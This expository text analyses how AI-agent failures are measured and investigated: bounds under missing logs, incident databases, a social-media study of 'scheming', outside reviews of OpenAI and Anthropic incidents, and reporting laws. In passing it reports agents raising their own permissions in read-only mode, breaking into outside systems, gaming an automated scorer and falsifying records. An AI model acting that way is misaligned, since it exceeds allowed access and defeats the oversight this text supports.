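Bounds should come first, because they are easy to calculate and anybody can check them. Here they are 15 and 40 per cent, or 11.5 and 44.8 per cent after allowing for sampling error. If the company's limit were 45 per cent or 10 per cent instead of 30, no model could improve on the bounds, which would already show that the failure rate was below the first limit or above the second.

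The gap between the bounds always equals the share of undecided cases. If that share is 2 per cent, the gap is so small that modelling is hardly worth the effort. At 25 per cent the gap is large, and the company would not narrow it by collecting ten times as many incidents with equally bad logs.

When the limit falls between the bounds, a model is useful if the company recorded something that predicts both failure and lost logs, such as crashes, and reviewers decided a fair number of cases of every kind. There should also be some outside reason to believe that lost and surviving cases are alike, because the data cannot show this. The company should still publish the bounds and the tipping point beside the model's estimate. *Eligibility for sacubitril/valsartan in heart failure across the ejection fraction spectrum*, a study of Swedish patients, took a similar approach to missing data on who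 qualified for the drug. It reported results with the gaps imputed, with patients counted as eligible wherever data were missing, and with incomplete records excluded.

How accurate the estimate must be also depends on its use. For deciding which of ten agents to investigate first, 25.8 per cent is a sensible estimate, and an error of a few points does little harm. A public claim that the agent is below the 30 per cent limit needs stronger evidence. The claim would be false if the odds of failure in the lost runs were a little over twice those in similar runs, which is quite plausible when crashes can destroy the evidence of what caused them. The company should therefore not make the claim. Nor should it rely on a model when the people whose agent is under review decide which logs survive, because they can influence the pattern the model assumes.

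A better option is to pay for full investigations of a random sample of the undecided cases. Suppose investigators pick 20 of the 100 at random, use disk recovery, backups and interviews to settle each one, and find that ten were failures. Wilson's formula gives a range of 30 to 70 per cent for all 100, which puts the overall failure rate between about 22.5 and 32.5 per cent. This range is less than half as wide as the original bounds, and it requires no assumption about why the other 80 verdicts are missing. The method only works if investigators can settle nearly all of the 20, since any they can't settle are likely to be the same sort of case that made the original estimate uncertain.

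## How public incident databases handle uncertain reports

The editors of public incident databases usually have only press reports, whereas a company can sometimes settle an undecided case by recovering a disk or interviewing an engineer. The editors record what people have claimed and indicate how well the sources support those claims, so the databases are useful for finding cases but risky to use for counting them.

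### One report's path into the AI Incident Database

Suppose a local business site publishes an article about the missing invoices. The journalist has seen no logs but quotes the customer, who blames "their AI". A reader submits the article to the AI Incident Database.

The submitter fills in a form with the article's title, author, publication date, web address and full text. Atherton and McGregor treat this step as preserving evidence, so the submitter removes adverts and menus but must not paraphrase the article. The submitted article is called a "report". The editors write their own short account of the event in a separate record, the "incident ID", which can have many reports attached.

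An editor then searches the database for the company, the product, the place and any distinctive phrases. If the deletion already has an incident ID, the editor adds the new article to it as another report, and would do the same for a later lawsuit or investigation. If a second customer loses a table in the same way a month later, the editor may file that event as a "variant", a distinct incident involving the same system, with similar causes and harm. An editor who can't tell whether two articles describe the same event should keep the new report and ask for a review.

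The editor also decides whether the article describes an incident or an issue, which is a danger that has not yet led to an event. The lost invoices are a specific harm, but the loss counts as an incident only if the AI system helped cause it. For example, Atherton and McGregor would exclude a data leak from a company's AI programme if ordinary access controls were at fault. Here, the only evidence of the agent's role is the customer's belief, so the editor has to word the entry cautiously.

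| What the sources support | How the editor words it |
|---|---|
| Someone's claim, or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| The company admits the event but disputes the cause | The event as fact, the cause as a claim |
| A court or regulator has found a violation | The finding as fact |
| A settlement without any admission | Still "alleged" |
| People dispute whether a video came from AI | A claim attributed to whoever made it |

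The incident's title might be "AI Agent Reportedly Deleted Customer's Invoices from Bookkeeping Software". The article doesn't name the model, and the editor must not guess the developer from market share. Atherton and McGregor also discourage the entry "Unknown". They prefer a general class, such as "AI coding assistants", if the source supports one, and a blank field if it doesn't. This is sensible for a single record, but it leaves incidents with unnamed developers out of any count by developer. If journalists name famous companies more often than obscure ones, the famous companies will look worse in those counts.

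The editor dates the incident to the day of the deletion if the article gives it. If not, the editor uses another date, such as that of a lawsuit or the first public report, with the article's publication date as a last resort. Sudden press interest in old events can therefore look like a spike in failures. The editor can use a short note to explain an unusual choice of date or to record that only one source links the event to AI.

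Editors of an incident database should revise an entry when new reporting undermines its central claim, and reclassify or remove it if nothing still supports AI involvement. For example, an entry might blame an AI system for deleting a table, and the hosting provider's disk copy might later show that a clean-up script deleted it. But somebody has to tell the editors, and a correction that no news outlet covers may never reach the database.

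### Events that do not fit one record

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and two schemes that coders had used to classify some of them. CSET's harm framework covered 214 incidents. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which relates a system's purpose and methods to the technical causes of its failure, covered 188. The review found four recurring problems.

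**Unclear timing.** Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Editors also had to choose between recording one incident and recording one for each family. They face the same choice with disinformation campaigns. The database has an entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and other entries for long-running Russian operations made up of many such acts.

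One system can harm many people in nearly the same way. Even a rare error in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people. A US regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports that group accidents like this often lack the details needed to tell them apart.

YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. It is unclear whether this harmed any individual viewer, but it may have harmed society by damaging political debate.

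Database editors sometimes lack facts that the developer has. In other cases, nobody can get the facts, either because someone has destroyed the logs or because nobody can know what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some of this uncertainty would remain even if reporting were mandatory.

The paper proposes variants for handling repeated failures, along with specialised collections such as a database of political deepfakes. For missing facts, it points to the GMF taxonomy, whose coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential", save the passage they relied on and explain their choice. Another coder can then upgrade or downgrade the label. CSET's coders reduced their disagreements by revising definitions and examples, but could not eliminate them. The paper offers less on timing and harm to society, where the database takes a broad view and lists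 such events.

I think the GMF labels are the most useful of these remedies, because an analyst can count causes with or without those labeled "potential". The main incident form has no equivalent field. Uncertainty appears instead in words like "reportedly" and in editors' notes, which a program that counts entries will ignore.

Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide also allows one entry for a campaign and another for a notable episode within it. This helps readers find both, but a count of entries includes the episode twice. The Dutch scandal is counted only once, regardless of how many families it harmed.

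### Entries built automatically from news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mostly on software to group and classify news reports. Ledford (2025) reports in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* that a commercial service called Event Registry groups news articles into events, and that each entry takes its headline and summary from the article on the most visited site. According to Mengesha and colleagues, language models then label each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first reports may become a second entry for the same event. The filters also let through "composite" stories, which discuss a trend or several cases together.

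Automated classification can give conflicting labels to reports of the same study. In March 2026, newspapers covered a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, that had collected nearly 700 cases of AI misconduct from social media. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the whole study as a single AI incident. It lists 15 articles from two days, each with a machine-written classification. Fourteen are labelled "incident", on the grounds that harm had occurred, and one is labelled "hazard", because "no direct harm has been reported". The articles all concern the same study, so the difference probably comes from how each journalist reported it.

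The two databases give very different counts.

| What was counted | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All entries, 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| US chatbots and self-harm, matching entries for 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| The same for 2025 | 12 | 77 |
| Individual self-harm cases among them, 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| The same for 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Labour-related incidents, to August 2024 | 57 | 600 |

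A larger database is not necessarily more complete. In Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm figures for 2025, the monitor had more than six times as many matching entries as the AI Incident Database, but only half as many individual cases after the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories. The monitor's matching entries rose almost tenfold between 2024 and 2025, while its individual cases rose from one to three.

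Ledford's labour figures for the two databases differ partly because he searched them differently. For the monitor, he used its "workers" label and counted only US entries since January 2023. That label also covers people who build AI systems, and 35 per cent of the entries concerned future threats. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so he searched all 721 of its incidents for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace". He then read the matches and kept fewer than half, excluding speculative harms and the internal affairs of AI companies. The tenfold gap is therefore weak evidence of which database covers labour better.

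### Counting screenshots from social media

Incidents that journalists don't cover may still appear on social media, where users post screenshots of what their agents did. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is the study behind the OECD's entry. News outlets said it found a fivefold rise in chatbots ignoring instructions, but the researchers counted a broader class of "scheming-related" incidents. These include cases where an AI system either acted against its user's or developer's intentions or concealed something, whereas scheming itself requires both.

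The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Step | What happened | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Software collected posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts and kept borderline ones | 183,420 posts |
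| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and its screenshots and scored it out of 9; posts needed at least 5 | 895 posts |
| Merging | Software grouped posts about the same event, and researchers checked 14 viral cases by hand | 698 incidents |

Screenshots are easy to fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to shared chats impossible to doctor, though a user can still steer a genuine chat towards bad behaviour. For screenshots, they relied mainly on instructing the scoring model to mark down jokes, memes, scams and promotions, and to judge whether the evidence was plausible. Posts scored below 5 if their context was unclear or if an ordinary error or the user's own prompt could explain them. The researchers also used the model to identify experiments, which they then excluded, though they call this step imperfect.

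These checks should remove many misleading posts but probably not a careful forgery. The researchers accept that some fakes may remain, and suggest that anyone who needs more certainty contact the person who posted.

The only incident to score 8, the highest score given, has much better support. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner published the agent's instructions. Most incidents (516 of 698) scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility. Several of the published examples also rely on an AI system's admission after its user confronted it, which is weak evidence of what happened.

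To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their weighted kappa was 0.70, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. That is good agreement, but only about one in 205 screened posts passed the filter. If the model passed just two of every 1,000 posts that should have failed, more than 360 of the 895 posts that passed would be false alarms. A test on 52 selected posts can't rule out an error rate that low.

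Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, screened posts rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints doesn't explain the rise. False alarms don't explain it either if the model's error rate stayed the same, because they would have grown only as fast as the screened posts and made the measured rise smaller than the real one.

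But the rise doesn't show that agents became more disobedient. The monthly count depends on how much people use agents, how often agents misbehave, how often users post about it and how many of those posts pass the filters. If use doubled, users became 75 per cent more likely to post, and the filters accepted 40 per cent more of the posts, the count would rise by

2 × 1.75 × 1.4 = 4.9

with no change in how often agents misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves suggest wider use of agents and closer attention to their behaviour as possible explanations.

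Incident reports can increase because a system is used more, as self-driving cars show. Mengesha and colleagues report that US crash reports for automated vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, the distance driven rose from an estimated 57 million miles to 187 million, so reported crashes per mile fell by about two fifths. The social-media study has no comparable measure of use.

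The collection is better evidence that certain behaviours occur outside laboratories. In one post, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in read-only mode, acknowledged the restriction in its written reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. If the post is authentic, this single case is enough to show that such behaviour can happen.

### Estimating what no database lists

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. The overall chance of an entry is the product of the chances at each stage. If a shocking reply from an American chatbot has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each stage, its overall chance is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. If a credit-scoring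 system that quietly penalises certain postcodes has a 50 per cent chance at each stage, the result is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent.

Coverage also depends on who is reading the news. 123 named contributors sent in 84 per cent of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, and most contributors submit stories they happen to come across. Mengesha and colleagues reasonably argue that stable biases largely cancel out when an analyst compares two periods, but a change in contributors or press interest can easily look like a trend in incidents.

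Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many incidents are missing from every list. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For incidents, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers on two lists, *m* the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should roughly equal the share of all incidents on the first:

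*m*/*n*₂ = *n*₁/*N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If one database lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 24 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 40/24, or 100 incidents. Together the databases list 76 different incidents, so about 24 are missing from both.

Independence means that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident any more likely to appear on the other. Databases that draw on the same press coverage violate this assumption. Suppose there were 200 incidents and journalists covered only 100 of them. If the first database picked up 60 of the covered incidents and the second independently picked up 40, they would share about 24, and the formula would again give 100. That estimate omits the 100 incidents that journalists never covered.

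Differences in prominence make the estimate even lower. Suppose 50 of the covered incidents made headlines and the other 50 appeared only in local papers.

| Incidents | In the first database | In the second | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prominent | 45 | 35 | 31.5 |
| 50 obscure | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | 33 |

The lists are the same length as before, but the larger overlap reduces the estimate to 60 × 40/33, or about 73. The formula could give an even stranger result for the real self-harm cases. If the monitor's three individual cases for 2025 were all among the AI Incident Database's six, the estimate would be 6 × 3/3 = 6, which would mean that the two lists together included every case in the country.

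Other errors push the estimate up. An analyst who fails to recognise 8 of the 24 shared incidents, because the two databases describe them differently, will estimate 60 × 40/16, or 150, incidents. Duplicate entries in the monitor also inflate it by making its list look longer. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but extra lists don't help with incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

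A second list should therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as insurance claims or a random survey of companies that use agents. If a survey finds 50 incidents and only two are among the 60 in the first database, the estimated total is 60 × 50/2, or 1,500. This estimate is very imprecise, since one more match would reduce it to 1,000. It will still be too low if companies hide the same incidents from surveyors and journalists.

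## Independence, access and withheld records

A company can often hide an AI failure because nobody outside has noticed it. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reports that the two organisations it reached had not detected anything. The same month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and the department flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic found that event by reading its own transcripts, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. If Anthropic had not looked, these cases would probably never have reached a reviewer or a database.

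Whoever holds the logs usually has a stake in the verdict. A developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit if its agent was at fault, while a company that only uses the agent may prefer to blame the agent rather than its own staff. The bookkeeping company in the invoices case holds the server log, employs both engineers and runs the clean-up script, so it would suit the company if the agent were responsible and somebody else had built it. Even honest investigators tend to stop looking once they find the answer they hoped for, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders. Their independence depends on who appoints and pays them, who sets the scope, what they can examine and who controls publication.

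### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the attack on Hugging Face, so the company under investigation chose its investigators. A company that does this can pass over investigators known to be harsh, and an investigator who hopes to be invited again has a reason to be lenient.

METR took no fee. It is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It did accept free computing credits from OpenAI and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, mostly to have AI agents read the transcripts.

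OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could use those credits. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once at OpenAI's initial limit of 40 million tokens a minute would take 2.7 hours, and the twelve searches METR ran would take about 33 hours. By the last visit, which lasted two days, OpenAI had raised the limit to 400 million, at which the twelve searches would take just over three hours. Under the first limit, the investigators would have had little time to follow up on what the searches found.

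The scope was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The terms excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its planned fixes. Readers therefore can't learn from METR's report whether OpenAI has solved the problem.

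The day before it reached the agreement, METR set out what it thought a proper investigation needed. According to The Decoder's summary, METR wanted investigators to determine who did what, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes.

| What METR proposed in July | What it had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
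| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits |

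OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This restriction may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from testing whether the model would have attacked another company under slightly different conditions. Because OpenAI encrypted the model rather than deleting it, a later investigator could still run that test if OpenAI agreed.

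OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR won the right to describe the scope and terms, and to state at the top whether the redactions mattered. The statement says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. This is useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction hides a server name or a finding. Some losses were still substantial. For example, METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts in public, so METR had to paraphrase others.

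METR's access was initially planned for only two days, but OpenAI extended the visits and provided more data after METR expressed doubts in early drafts about how complete the data were. METR's right to publish the limitations probably gave it some leverage, since OpenAI could either provide more data or let the public read that the data were incomplete.

### The dispute over those terms

METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It states that these considerations influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's emphasis and tone. Such pressure can influence the choice of which anecdotes to put first much more easily than it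 can influence a count, such as the number of transcripts with falsified entries.

Some of the criticism came from people close to the investigation. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the three investigators. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, he said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, said the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day. The investigation was first planned to last two days, which would have been too short to discover this.

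Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the argument that trade secrets justify such tight limits. She pointed out that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, objected that there was no oversight or licensing.

OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the lessons to support future investigations better. METR's worry about deterrence is the more persuasive defence. While access is voluntary, a developer that expects a damaging report can refuse it, leaving the public with only the developer's own account. The public would then lose substantial detail, since METR's report was much more detailed than OpenAI's on the week it covered.

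However, this defence supports accepting weak terms only while companies have the right to refuse access. If the law required access after a serious incident, investigators would no longer need to worry about being invited back. But staff who talk freely to invited investigators may say less to official ones with a lawyer present. METR found the researchers it spoke to forthcoming, and learned much of what it understood about how OpenAI had built the datasets from them. A reasonable compromise would be to require companies to provide the records and to protect staff who speak voluntarily.

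### What has changed since July

Anthropic's incidents show that preparing records for outside review can reveal gaps before the reviewer reads them. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August that this search had missed a set of transcripts, because it was assembling material to share with METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran a first scan over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that scan flagged, but found nothing else as severe.

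METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents by October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In November, METR published findings on how fast Anthropic is developing its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the incident investigation. The November findings therefore can't count as an outside assessment of the break-ins.

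The stated terms of access have improved somewhat. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has six members and still can't access customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish.

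Two reviews from that autumn suggest that formal rights are a poor guide to how much the public gets to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later, as part of a project with far more access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's cuts to that project's main report removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

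Deeper access unsurprisingly led to heavier redaction, since the reviewers had more secrets to write about. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. An unused veto doesn't prove that a review was independent, because the reviewers knew about the veto while writing.

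Who should appoint and pay evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but it named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, a standard that would rule out Accenture.

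### What the law requires

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports mandatory reporting, told The New York Times that he could not know whether the OpenAI incident was unprecedented because companies don't have to report such events. US federal law generally doesn't require these reports, but the European Union and some American states have begun to require them.

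The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These rules probably don't cover a bookkeeping agent, which is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but does not specifically require an agent's written reasoning or a note of who approved each action. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to settle a case like the missing invoices.

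Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The Act does not quantify that likelihood, but it clearly requires less than proof. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

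An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

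California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models rather than to particular uses.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link | At most 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, from December 2027 |
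| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York | A safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | January 2027 |

Under California's narrow definition of a reportable incident, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it. California's reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will see only anonymised summaries.

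EU Directive 2024/2853 on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant shows that a claim for damage is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

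If an agent deletes a family's photographs and its developer ignores an order to hand over the trace, the family no longer has to prove that the agent was defective. It may still have to prove that the defect caused the loss. The bookkeeping company's customer could not use the same rule, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes.

A company can't disclose a log it never made, which might seem to reward bad logging. The directive partly addresses this problem, since its recitals say that a court should also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires. But because the AI Act's logging duties have been postponed, this will have little effect on most AI systems until the end of 2027.

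### When a missing record counts against its holder

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a missing record would have hurt whoever failed to produce it. It is a natural conclusion to draw, and sometimes it is justified. Whether it is depends on how often innocent holders withhold the same sort of record. By Bayes' rule,

odds of failure after a refusal = odds before × (*g*/*h*),

where *g* is the chance that the holder refuses if its agent failed, and *h* is the chance that it refuses if its agent did not. If *g* and *h* are equal, the refusal changes nothing, however suspicious it looks.

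In the invoices case, the reviewers put the probability of an unauthorised deletion by the agent at 0.56, or odds of 1.27. Suppose the hosting provider recovers the lost trace and gives it to the company, which reads it and refuses to show it to the reviewers. If companies refuse 80 per cent of the time when the trace shows a failure and 40 per cent when it doesn't, the odds double to 2.55 and the probability rises to 0.72. With the losses used earlier, the reviewers would still publish "undetermined", because that verdict has the lowest expected loss between 0.30 and 0.80. If the company never releases customers' data to anyone, the refusal rates *g* and *h* are both 1 and the probability stays at 0.56.

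The two rates are hard to estimate. Withheld records have sometimes come out later through a court order or a leak, and reviewers can learn something from those cases, but they are few and unusual. Reviewers usually do better to try a range of values and see whether the verdict changes. Here, refusal would have to be more than about three times as common among guilty holders as among innocent ones to raise the probability above 0.80.

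Reviewers can also make a refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it, such as protecting trade secrets or another customer's data in the trace. Those reasons mostly disappear if the reviewers offer to let a trusted outsider read the trace in confidence and report only whether it contains the delete command. Suppose that with this offer innocent companies refuse only 10 per cent of the time, while guilty ones still refuse 80 per cent. A refusal now multiplies the odds of guilt by eight and raises the probability to 0.91. METR's statements about redactions work on a similar principle, because someone without the company's interest in secrecy has seen what the public can't.

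When a restart accidentally erases 40 minutes of a trace, the gap is not evidence about the company's honesty. It may still be evidence about the agent if the action that caused the failure also tends to crash the container. Reviewers should assess that possibility using crash data, not suspicion of the company.

If a company deletes all logs after 30 days, a log missing in week six is not evidence that the agent failed, because it would have been deleted either way. The policy itself may still deserve criticism, since a company that expected embarrassing logs would have a reason to choose a short period. A legal minimum, such as the AI Act's six months, addresses this better than guessing at motives in individual cases. Once a customer has complained, the company knows that the log matters, and letting the scheduled deletion go ahead is then a choice to lose it.

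When a company chooses to withhold or delete logs, the details help to separate *g* from *h*. It is suspicious if the company departs from its usual schedule, deletes only the relevant hours, or releases the logs that clear its agent and withholds the rest. If it releases 90 per cent of the logs that clear its agents and 10 per cent of those that don't, a refusal multiplies the odds of failure by nine.

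Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal court may act if a party loses electronic records it should have preserved for litigation because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. But it may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if it finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. Carelessness isn't enough, which makes sense because careless companies lose helpful records as well as harmful ones.

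Under the EU directive, courts presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence, whatever its intent. This gives companies a reason to produce their records and spares claimants from having to prove what only the company can see. Those are good reasons for deciding who should pay, but they don't show that the product was defective. An editor at the AI Incident Database, which records a court's findings as fact, should therefore note when a finding rests on a presumption. Suppose courts rule against a developer in 20 cases, and 12 of those rulings rest only on its failure to disclose. An analyst who counts 20 proven failures includes 12 that were only presumed, and will make the developer's agents look worse than those of a developer that hands over its logs.
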